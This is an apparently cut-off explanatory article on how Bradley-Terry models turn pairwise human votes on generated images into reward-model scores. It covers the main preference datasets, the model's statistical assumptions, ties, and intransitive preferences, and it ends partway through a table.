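# Bradley-Terry preference models for generated images: what they capture about aesthetics and what they miss

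## How votes between two images become a reward model

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E, Midjourney, FLUX and Qwen-Image take a written description, called a prompt, and return a matching picture. Most current generators start with random noise and turn it into an image over a series of steps. Diffusion models remove the noise gradually, while flow-matching models follow a learned path from noise to picture (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*). Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield any number of images. Some look fine, and others have a garbled sign or a hand with six fingers.

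To sort these images without asking a person every time, developers usually use a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single numerical score. The network learns to score images from records of people choosing between two of them. Developers nearly always relate these choices to scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It calculates the odds of each choice from the difference between the two images' scores.

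### Why people choose instead of rating

An alternative to votes is to have people rate each image out of ten, which researchers tried first. The Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset contains almost 200,000 such ratings of generated images. Ratings of this kind were used to train an "aesthetic predictor" that scores any image from 1 to 10 and ignores the prompt. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion used this predictor to filter their training images.

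People use rating scales differently. One person's 7 is another's 5, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. Choosing between two images for the same prompt doesn't depend on how someone uses a scale. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) observed in *ImageReward* that an individual can easily pick a favourite from a pair, even though a group can hardly agree on criteria. Their annotators still rated every image on seven-point scales before ranking the images, and the reward model learned from the rankings.

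The layout of the question matters too. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, piloted three versions: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last produced the most agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. Machine judges seem to have a similar difficulty with absolute scores. *RealGen* (2025), a paper on photorealistic generation, reports that single-image scores from AI models were unreliable, and its evaluation instead has GPT-5 pick the more realistic of two images.

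However, a choice between two images shows only which one a person prefers, not how much they like either. Someone who finds both ugly and someone who finds both beautiful can make the same choice.

### From a click to a training example

Kirstain and colleagues built a web app to collect the votes in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. A user signs in and types a prompt, such as "A panda bear as a mad scientist". Two images appear, and the user clicks the one they prefer or marks a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user votes again, which continues until they change the prompt.

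Each click adds one preference pair to the dataset: the prompt, the two images and a label. The label is 1 and 0 if the first image won, 0 and 1 if the second did, and a half each for a tie. The dataset also keeps an anonymous code for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses those codes to fit separate rewards to the 631 users with the most pairs. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) did not track which annotator made each choice in HPDv2, the second Human Preference Dataset, so nobody can recover one person's taste from it. Developers of the standard reward models ignore voters' identities anyway and train on the choices of many annotators as if one person had made them all, which yields a pooled score.

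Many preference pairs come from rankings of more than two images. In the training part of HPDv2, one annotator ranked four images for each prompt. Each ranking yields six pairs, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 preference pairs. This saves a great deal of work, but it also guarantees that the pairs from a single ranking are consistent. If an annotator places A above B and B above C, the data will contain A above C whether or not the annotator would have chosen A in a direct comparison, so these pairs cannot reveal a cycle in the annotator's preferences.

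Wu and colleagues built the first version of the Human Preference Score (HPS) from the chat logs of a Discord channel where a bot made images on request, rather than by asking people which images they preferred. Users who liked one of the results sent it back to the bot for refinement, and the researchers counted this as a vote for that image over the other results. They extracted 25,205 such choices by 2,659 people. The method captures real behaviour, but a user may send back an image because it has promise rather than because they like it best.

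Dataset builders screen both votes and annotators before training, so the votes that reach the network agree with one another more than the public's would. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged implausibly fast. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 9 to 19 judgements for each pair they sent to annotators, and kept for training only those with a confidence level above 95%. They admitted only annotators who matched a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Xu and colleagues turned away applicants who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators.

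### From training examples to a score

The reward models of 2023 started from networks that already connected pictures with words. CLIP, the most common of these, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, or long list of numbers. CLIP was trained on captioned web images to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The similarity of the two vectors is a single number that measures how well a picture fits a caption, but it is a poor guide to which picture people like.

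Training on preference pairs changes what the network's score measures. For each pair, the network scores both images, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference into a predicted probability that the person chose the first image. The training procedure compares this prediction with the label and adjusts the network's weights slightly, so that the chosen image's score rises relative to the rejected one's. For a tie, it moves the two scores closer together. Kirstain and colleagues trained their reward model, PickScore, for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, somewhat less than one pass through their data. This took under an hour on eight graphics processors.

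ImageReward uses BLIP, another image-text network. CLIP encodes image and text separately and compares them only at the end, whereas ImageReward mixes the two sets of features through cross-attention, and a small network on top turns the result into one number. Xu and colleagues found that the model quickly memorised its training pairs and froze some of its layers to prevent this.

Since 2025, vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, have displaced both. HPSv3 puts a small scoring network on top of Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters. The network outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score, so that training can allow for doubtful labels. When Ma and colleagues trained the smaller CLIP under the same conditions, it predicted 63.5% of the choices in their test set, compared with 76.9% for Qwen2-VL. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image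 Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a still larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. They append a special marker after the prompt and image, and a single layer converts the model's internal state at that marker into the score.

Input resolution has also grown, from 224 pixels a side in HPSv2 to 448 in HPSv3. Current generators commonly produce images 1,024 pixels a side, so resizing them may remove fine texture and small lettering before the model scores them.

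### The main datasets

Four of these reward models appeared in 2023: HPS in March, ImageReward in April, PickScore in May and HPSv2 in June. They date from the era of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, although Ban and colleagues still used PickScore as one of their two preference rewards in 2026. HPSv3 followed in 2025, and *HPSv3++* (2026) extends it with pairs from a newer generator. The Arena votes come from a public website, also known as LMArena, where visitors compare images from two unnamed generators.

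| Dataset | Size | Who voted | What they had to judge | Source of the images | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB, 2023 | 136,892 pairs | Annotators hired through a data company | Rate prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, then rank 4 to 9 images | Stable Diffusion, from the public archive DiffusionDB | ImageReward |
| Pick-a-Pic, 2023 | 583,747 training pairs; over 1 million in a later release | 4,375 app users, judging images for their own prompts | Pick the preferred image or a tie | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | PickScore |
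| HPDv2, 2023 | 798,090 pairs | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Rank by universal and personal aesthetic appeal, with prompt match secondary | Nine generators, among them DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0; photographs | HPSv2 |
| HPDv3, 2025 | 1.17 million pairs | Screened annotators; Midjourney users | Pick the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and more | 16 generators, among them FLUX.1 dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3; photographs | HPSv3 |
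| HPDv3++, 2026 | 212,000 pairs | Annotators under two rounds of inspection | Two separate questions: prompt match (95,000 pairs) and aesthetics (117,000) | Qwen-Image only | HPSv3++ |
| Arena votes, April 2025 to June 2026 | About 5 million pairs | Visitors to the Arena website | One overall vote between two unnamed generators | More than 100 generators | Arena reward model |

The column on what people had to judge matters most because "preference" covers several different tasks. Kirstain and colleagues left the criteria to the user. Wu and colleagues told the HPDv2 annotators to choose an attractive, undistorted image over an ugly or blurred one even if the second followed the prompt better, and to decide by prompt match only when the images were otherwise close. In ImageRewardDB, fidelity and harmlessness usually outranked prompt match. The HPDv3 instructions included the warning "do not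 only consider the text and image correlation". A reward model trained on any of these datasets reflects the instructions people were given as well as their taste.

HPSv3 is trained on votes collected under different instructions. Of its roughly 1.5 million training pairs, 350,000 come from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageRewardDB and 250,000 from HPDv2. The mixture gives broad coverage, but the resulting score doesn't correspond to any single question that voters were asked.

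HPDv3++ avoids that problem by asking about prompt match and aesthetics separately, but its filtering creates another. It removed a label whenever two automatic judges, a vision-language model and HPSv3, both disagreed with the human. This cut about 309,000 raw pairs to 212,000. Many of the removed labels may have been careless, but the rule also removes choices that HPSv3 could not predict, and a successor has the most to learn from those.

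### What developers do with the scores

A reward model can be used to filter training data. Wu and colleagues used HPS to score a large archive of generated images and picked out the clear winners and losers for each prompt. They put the words "Weird image." in front of the losers' prompts and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both groups. They could then give the generator that phrase as a description of what to avoid.

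Scores can also be used to pick the best of several images without changing the generator. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts and used PickScore to select one per prompt. Human judges preferred its selection to a random image made from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's selection 85.1% of the time. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers, so the exact figures need some caution. Ma and colleagues repeat the selection. They use HPSv3 to pick the best image of a batch, have the generator blend it with noise and make new variants from it, and then use HPSv3 to pick again.

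Making a hundred images to keep one takes a lot of computation. The third use of the score is to train the generator, with the aim of making its images better in the first place. Xu and colleagues noticed that ImageReward could tell good images from bad ones before generation had finished, after about 30 of 40 steps. Their method, ReFL, stops at a random step from 30 onward, predicts the finished image, scores it and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. In reinforcement learning methods, the generator produces a batch of images, and training shifts it towards those with high scores, often with a penalty for straying far from the original generator. Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the generator itself.

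The last use is comparing generators. Developers run each generator on a fixed list of prompts and average the scores; the HPSv2 benchmark has 3,200 prompts in four styles. Errors on individual images matter less here than in single choices, because they can cancel out in the average. When Ma and colleagues compared such averages with human rankings of generators, the rank correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.30 for plain CLIP, where 1 would mean the same order.

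### Leaderboards and reward models

People also compare image generators by vote without a reward model. On a public leaderboard, or arena, visitors choose between two images from unnamed generators, and the site fits a rating to each generator, commonly called an Elo rating after the system used in chess. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, gives the Bradley-Terry formula as the basis of these arenas. A reward model uses the same statistics but computes a score for any image, including images from generators that nobody has voted on.

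This explains why a leaderboard can manage with so few votes. The developers of the image generator Boogu-Image copied Arena's procedure in-house and collected a little over 4,000 votes among nine generators. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports the same ranking as on the public site and a correlation of 0.986 between the two sets of ratings. Estimating nine ratings takes far less data than training a network that has to handle every possible prompt and picture.

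A rating still depends on which prompts the organisers allow. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba's researchers left prompts involving Chinese text out of their own arena because most of the competing generators could not render it reliably. That was fair to the competitors, but it meant the ratings did not measure that skill. Even the top generator will lose on some prompts, and the leaderboard cannot show which ones.

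Kirstain and colleagues used 14,000 real votes on images from 45 generator configurations to compute an Elo rating for each configuration. They then replaced every human choice with the one PickScore predicted and computed the ratings again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.790, compared with 0.313 using plain CLIP's predictions. PickScore reproduced much of the ranking from human votes, though some configurations would change places.

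## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes and what its score means

PickScore, ImageReward and their successors all build on the Bradley-Terry model. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) credit it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

Let s(A) and s(B) be the scores of two images made for the same prompt. The model sets the probability that a person chooses A at

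P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The equation is easier to read if each image has a strength w, a positive number equal to exp(s):

P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

An image of strength 4 beats an image of strength 1 in four votes out of five. Its odds of winning are 4 to 1, the ratio of the strengths. The natural logarithm of those odds, 1.39, is the difference between the two scores.

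### Two derivations

Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen ways to arrive at this equation. Two of them show most clearly what it assumes about people.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from choices among several options. Suppose someone picking a favourite from four images picks A 40% of the time, B 10%, C 30% and D 20%. If C and D are removed, Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between A and B to stay at 4 to 1, so the person picks A 80% of the time. In general, the chance of picking an image from a smaller set equals its chance in the full set divided by the combined full-set chances of the images that remain. For a set of two, this is the strength formula above, with each image's share in the full set as its strength. Doubling all the strengths doesn't change the chances, because they depend only on the ratios between strengths.

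Luce thought the axiom plausible for simple decisions, but he expected the result of a complex decision made in stages to depend on the stages. Someone decides in stages if they first reject every image with malformed hands and then pick the most beautiful of the rest.

The Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived from a 1927 proposal by the psychologist Louis Thurstone that people compare noisy impressions. Each image makes an impression equal to its true value plus random noise, and the person chooses the image with the stronger impression. Image A therefore wins when the noise on B minus the noise on A is less than A's lead in true value. If this difference in noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability that A wins. Thurstone used normal noise, which gives a slightly different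 probability curve.

One argument for a logistic difference concerns how an impression forms. If the impression averages many small sensations, its noise tends towards the normal distribution. If the strongest sensation alone decides it, the noise usually tends towards a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two such noises is logistic. Nobody chose the model for image votes on these grounds. The choice seldom matters much, since Hamilton and colleagues note that the normal and logistic versions usually give very similar fits. However, *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cautions that the choice of noise can significantly affect the statistical inference of the scores.

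The source of the noise matters more, because it changes what a predicted probability means. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the noise to differences between annotators. In their version, each annotator has a fixed bias towards or against each item and always makes the same choice, so the randomness comes from which annotator is asked. The same formula follows if all annotators are alike but their choices vary from day to day. A predicted 80% can therefore mean that 80% of people always prefer image A to image B, or that any one person will choose A on 80% of occasions.

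### What two results imply about a third

Suppose A beats B in 80% of votes, and B beats C in 80%. The odds are 4 to 1 each time, so A's score is 1.386 (the natural log of 4) above B's, and B's is the same amount above C's. That puts A's score 2.77 above C's. Adding the score differences is the same as multiplying the odds, so the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 16 to 1, or in about 94% of votes.

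Thurstone's version gives 95% here, and few experiments could detect the difference from 94%. The two versions differ more when the results are lopsided. If A beats B in 95% of votes and B beats C in 95% of votes, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that C will beat A about once in 362 votes, while Thurstone's predicts about once in 2,000.

People's votes could easily violate the 94% prediction. If A also beat C in only 80% of votes, no three scores would reproduce the results. With equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, the best-fitting scores predict 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C, so every prediction is off by 7 points. Psychologists test for such violations using conditions called stochastic transitivity.

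A few votes can form a cycle even when the model is correct. With the probabilities from the first example, one vote on each of the three pairs produces a cycle about 7.5% of the time, and the two possible directions are equally likely. A cycle that persists over many votes does contradict the model, but the fitted scores won't show it. When every image has its own free score, the fit depends only on which pairs people compared and how many votes each image won. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margin, all three images win equally often and get equal scores, as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

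### The training loss

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the votes are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss, a quantity to reduce. For a pair in which image W won and image L lost, the loss is

loss = −log P(W over L) = log(1 + exp(−(s(W) − s(L))))

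*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes Bradley-Terry training as logistic regression on score differences. The loss is 0.11 if the network gave the winner a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%.

Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the actual result. If the network gave the winner a 90% chance, the push is 0.1, and if it gave the winner a 10% chance, the push is 0.9, so surprising votes have the most influence. This is useful when the network is wrong but harmful when the annotator clicked the wrong image.

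The step changes the network's weights, though, so it can also change the scores of images outside the pair. If the winning image was in sharper focus, other sharp images may score slightly higher too, including images for other prompts, even if the person chose the winner for another reason.

Increasing the winner's score lead always lowers the loss, but never to zero. If each image's score can be set independently, the best-fitting scores can therefore be infinite. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are finite exactly when, for every split of the images into two groups, some image in each group has beaten one in the other. A ranking of four images always breaks this condition, since the top image never loses. The votes alone then put no upper limit on the top image's lead, so its size depends on the network's shared weights and on when training stops.

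In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a video reward model on data that included easy pairs of real footage and generated clips. The loss kept widening the score gap on these pairs, and the network learned to rely on superficial artefacts at the expense of the fine differences between similar clips. The researchers then set a moving cap equal to the average gap on the hard pairs, and easy pairs whose gap exceeded it contributed nothing more to training. A large gap between two scores may therefore partly reflect how long training lasted and which pairs it included.

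### The premises

The derivations and the loss rest on five premises:

1. For a given prompt, one number holds everything about an image that bears on the choice. Its composition, its colours, its defects and its match to the prompt must all trade off against one another on a single scale.

2. The odds depend only on the difference between the two numbers. An image that leads by 2 wins 88% of the time whether the scores are 9 and 7 or 3 and 1, and whether it appears on the left or on the right.

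3. Other images make no difference. The odds between A and B stay the same if C is on the screen too, or was there a moment ago. Pick-a-Pic's carried-over winners and ImageRewardDB's rankings of up to nine images could both break this premise.

4. Annotators are interchangeable and make their choices independently. A crowd split between two opposite tastes counts the same as a crowd of undecided people. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that several comparisons by the same person are probably not independent. The six pairs from one HPDv2 ranking are a clear case.

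5. The noise is the same for every pair. Suppose two images are identical except that one is slightly sharper. Nearly everyone may pick the sharper one, although they like the two about equally. Between a portrait and a landscape, an equally small difference in liking might produce an almost even split. The model has to explain the first result with a large difference in score and the second with a small one.

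The spread that HPSv3 attaches to each score loosens the fifth premise a little, but not the first.

### Ties

People often can't decide between two images, but the formula doesn't allow for ties because its two probabilities add up to 1. One workaround is to count a tie as half a win for each image, as in Pick-a-Pic. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the same treatment in rankings of chatbots.

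In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the model with a threshold. If the difference between two impressions is smaller than the threshold, the person calls a tie. A parameter θ of at least 1 sets how often this happens:

P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + θ w(B))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A over B) − P(B over A)

When θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the original. When θ = 2, two equally strong images each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, A wins 67% of the votes, B wins 11% and 22% are ties. To compute an image's chance of winning from the scores, the model first subtracts the logarithm of θ from that image's score.

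When annotators have no tie button, they must choose an image even if they see no difference. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that they then pick at random. In the last example, half of the tied 22% go to each image, so A now wins 78% of the votes and B 22%. The odds are 3.5 to 1, and the ordinary model estimates a lead of 1.25 when the true lead is 1.39. Liu and colleagues prove that such forced choices always shrink the estimated leads. The order of the images stays the same. Counting a tie as half a win has the same effect on average, because picking at random also gives each image half of the tied votes.

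When ties are rare, counting them as half-wins shrinks the gaps between scores only slightly. Cattelan reanalyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities two at a time and were undecided in about 11% of their answers. Using Thurstone's version of the model, she estimates London's lead over Stockholm, the least popular university, at 0.982 when ties count as half-wins and 0.998 when the model includes a threshold for ties. Ties probably matter more for current image generators, whose outputs for the same prompt can be almost equally good.

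Because of the threshold, A beats B by 6 to 1 among the decided votes in the example above, although A is only four times as strong. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares Rao and Kupper's extension with Davidson's 1970 extension, which keeps these odds at 4 to 1 and so agrees with Luce's axiom. Which is better for image votes depends on how people use the tie button. Cheng and colleagues train their video reward model with a loss that allows for ties, but counting each tie as half a win for each side, or offering no tie option, is more common.

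### Few votes per image

Leaderboards suit the Bradley-Terry model well because they compare each competitor many times. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot arena with 130 competitors and more than 1.7 million votes, where each competitor appears in over 26,000 votes on average. In the reward-model setting they analyse, each item appears in only one pair, so there are half as many votes as items, far fewer than are needed to estimate a separate score for every item. HPDv2 has only slightly more comparisons, with three pairs for each training image.

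Because so few votes aren't enough to estimate an image's score, the network computes it from the image's features, much as a sports analyst might predict a new team's results from its players and budget. Statisticians had adapted the Bradley-Terry model to use features in this way by 1973. A new image's score is therefore a prediction based on about how strongly images with similar features tended to beat others in training.

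Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the network's score differences approach the true ones if the true score varies smoothly with the features and the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof also assumes that the features capture whatever people respond to. If two images have the same features, the network gives them the same score, however differently people vote on them. This can happen when resizing erases the brushwork that decided a vote.

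Large differences are also harder to estimate than small ones. A lead of 4.6 means the image wins 99% of the votes, and a lead of 6.9 means it wins 99.9%. Telling these apart would take hundreds of votes on the same pair, and reward datasets rarely have more than one or two. Sun and colleagues conclude that reliably estimating the size of a difference requires comparing items of fairly similar quality.

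### No zero point, and no common scale across prompts

Adding 10 to every image's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predicted votes don't change either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as a general property of the model. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mark the border between good and bad images, and a score of 8 is high or low only in comparison with other scores.

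Zhao proves a stronger result for reward models. When both items in every pair belong to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change any prediction. Suppose two pictures of a cat score 3 and 1, and two pictures of a cathedral score 2 and 0. A reward model that scored the cathedrals 12 and 10 would predict the same votes. The votes therefore can't show whether the best cat picture is better than the best cathedral picture. Cattelan describes the same problem in taste tests, where researchers can combine two studies of drinks only if at least one drink appears in both. Two prompts in a preference dataset are usually like two studies with no drink in common.

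A trained network still scores every image on one scale, and because it uses the same features for every prompt, its scores may be partly comparable between prompts. If it learns from many prompts that blurry pictures lose, it will tend to give low scores to every image for a prompt that produced only blurry ones. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) looked for such information in six reward models for text. Each model picked the top 30% of all the answers to 378 prompts, with four answers per prompt, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The chosen answers had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the chosen answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33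 points. The two largest drops came from models trained on pairs.

So the scores contained some information about which prompts had better answers, although no vote had required this, and the information was far from complete. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on average ratings as well as on differences within a prompt. The answers these models selected were rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. They also found that the models that ranked answers best within a prompt did not select the best answers overall. Image reward models may behave differently, but this result is a good reason not to treat accuracy on ordinary preference pairs as evidence that scores are comparable across prompts.

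*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds about 37,000 pairs in which the image stays the same and the prompt changes, for example from a correct caption to one with the colours swapped. These pairs test whether the reward model recognises what the image shows. The image's attractiveness cancels out, just as a constant for each prompt cancels out in ordinary pairs. In principle, a chain of both kinds of pair could link two prompts and put their scores on the same scale. But the paper's ordinary pairs come from ImageRewardDB and the new ones mostly from unrelated visual reasoning datasets, so most ImageRewardDB prompts remain unconnected.

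Sun and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. The theory allows this, and they show that such pairs should differ more in quality on average, which makes the votes more reliable. They assume that answers to different prompts have true values on one scale, which is doubtful for images. Someone choosing between a cat and a cathedral may vote for the subject they prefer, and then the score will measure the appeal of the prompt along with the quality of the picture. Votes between very unequal images are also easier to get right but less informative about the size of the difference.

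### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry formula. To pick the best of several answers, the model only has to rank them correctly, giving the higher score to whichever of two is truly better. They call this order consistency. Squaring a set of positive scores, or taking their logarithms, would change the predicted vote probabilities but not which item scores highest. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a model to predict correct probabilities, which is harder than getting the order right.

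As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict from an item alone whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the score. In more than 12,000 training runs with language models, they found this effective and more flexible. Order consistency also needs weaker assumptions about noise. Annotators only have to be more accurate when the true difference is larger, and the curve need not be logistic. But the approach still relies on the first premise, that there is a true order to recover.

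Whether the order of the scores is enough depends on how developers use them. The table shows which uses are affected by adding a separate constant to each prompt's scores, and which are affected by stretching all the scores without changing their order.

| Use of the scores | Changes with a constant for each prompt? | Changes with an order-preserving stretch? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several images for one prompt | No | No |
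| Keeping the highest-scoring images across many prompts | Yes | No |
| Predicting how often people will choose one image over another | No | Yes |
| Comparing generators by their average score on the same prompts | No | Yes |
| Training a generator with a penalty for straying from the original | No | Yes |
| Adding the score to another reward, then comparing images for one prompt | No | Yes |

In an average, one large score difference can outweigh several small ones. If a generator beats its rival by 0.2 on each of three prompts and loses by 1 on the fourth, it has the better image on three of the four prompts but the lower average. The constants cancel out only if both generators get the same prompts, so average scores from different lists of prompts aren't comparable.

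In training with a penalty, the size of a score difference determines how far the generator shifts. Zhao shows that, ideally, each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(s/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1, where s is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, if one image scores 1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7. Doubling all the scores keeps the order the same but raises this factor to 7.4. A developer can undo this uniform stretch by doubling β, but there is no such simple correction for an uneven stretch, such as the inflated gaps that Cheng and colleagues saw on easy pairs.

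Combining several rewards raises the same problem. If preference scores range over ten points and a check of prompt adherence ranges from 0 to 1, the sum will mostly follow the preference scores. Ban and colleagues therefore rescale each reward by its mean and spread in the current training batch before adding the rewards together. They then subtract the average for the 24 images that share a prompt, which removes any constant added to all of that prompt's scores. But between the rescaling and the subtraction, their method cancels the preference reward of any image in which a detector finds a known fault, such as garbled text, if that reward is above the batch average. Each batch mixes images from 48 prompts, so a prompt's constant can still determine whether a faulty image loses its preference reward.

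## Whether preferences between images can be put on one scale

Even picking the best of four images by score assumes that the images have an order. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the share of people who prefer image A to B and the share who prefer B to C together determine the share who prefer A to C. Psychologists have tested both assumptions on paintings, photographs and faces. Leaderboards provide a little evidence about generated images.

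### Three kinds of transitivity

Suppose A beats B in at least half of the votes, and B beats C in at least half. The conditions called weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity then limit how A can fare against C. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, define them as follows:

- Weak: A beats C in at least half of the votes.
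- Moderate: A's share of the votes against C is at least the smaller of the other two majorities.
- Strong: A's share against C is at least the larger of the other two majorities.

Suppose people prefer image A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires that they prefer A to C at least 50% of the time, moderate at least 70%, and strong at least 80%.

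The Bradley-Terry model implies strong transitivity. A's lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger lead always means a higher probability. The model also predicts an exact probability, 90% in this example. A result of 82% would satisfy strong transitivity but contradict the model.

Images can have a clear order that the fitted scores get wrong. Suppose A beats both B and C in 55% of votes, while B beats C in 90%. Majorities put A first, B second and C third, and weak and moderate transitivity both hold. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the scores rank images by their total wins. With one vote per pair, A wins 1.10 votes on average and B wins 1.35, so B gets the highest score even though most people prefer A to B. When weak transitivity fails, the majorities form a cycle and no order fits them.

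### Where cycles come from

A single person can produce a cycle by weighing different things in different comparisons. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. He showed the chances as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, and people tended to choose the one with the bigger prize. The difference in chances was obvious when they compared the first and last gambles in the series, and some of the same people then chose the likelier one.

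Something similar could happen with images if people choose between two by counting the criteria on which each is better. Suppose the ranking from best to worst is A, B, C for colour; B, C, A for composition; and C, A, B for detail. Someone who counts this way will choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Later analyses have weakened Tversky's evidence. He chose his eight participants because they had shown signs of intransitive choices in a trial session, and he asked each of them about every pair many times. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that a person's ranking can change between sessions, so repeated choices may mix several rankings that are each consistent. They reanalyzed data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found many of the datasets compatible with this explanation. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and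 animals*, cite the same group for the estimate that intransitive choices make up less than 5% of the data.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three judges rank three images from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each image wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the majority choice gets 67% of the votes in each. More votes from judges with the same mix of rankings would not change the prediction.

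A person who ranks three images consistently can agree with at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In a crowd of consistent people, the percentages who agree with each preference therefore average at most 67%. If the average is higher, some individuals must have made cyclic choices themselves.

Cycles can occur even when each image makes a single overall impression, if reactions to some images vary more than reactions to others. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) gives the example of Efron's dice. The first die has four 4s and two 0s, the second has only 3s, the third has two 6s and four 2s, and the fourth has three 5s and three 1s. Each die beats the next two times out of three, and the fourth beats the first just as often. If a roll represents a viewer's reaction, the second die resembles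 a pleasant stock photograph that everyone finds acceptable, and the third resembles an image that a third of viewers love. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such cycles by assuming equal noise for every pair.

Opposed tastes can cancel out in a pooled score even when preferences don't form a cycle. Hübner and Goodarzi (2025), in *Individual preferences for certain types of spirals*, had 118 people rate the beauty of 15 spirals on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. The average ratings ranged only from 46 to 57, although 33 people strongly preferred evenly spaced spirals and 45 preferred spirals that widen quickly. The average ratings of these two groups correlated at −0.96. The participants rated the spirals rather than choosing between them, but a score fitted to everybody's votes would have the same problem.

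### The ranking part and the cyclic part

A complete table of comparisons can have a cyclic component even when the majority preferences in it form no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits any such table of numerical comparisons, such as winning margins in sport, into a part that scores can explain and a part built only from cycles. Okahara and colleagues apply the same split to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that one item beats another.

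An image's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the other images, divided by the number of images. The differences between these scores form the ranking part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The table shows this for two cases. In the first, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 80% of votes. The second is the case of the three judges above.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
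|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every pair: log-odds | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
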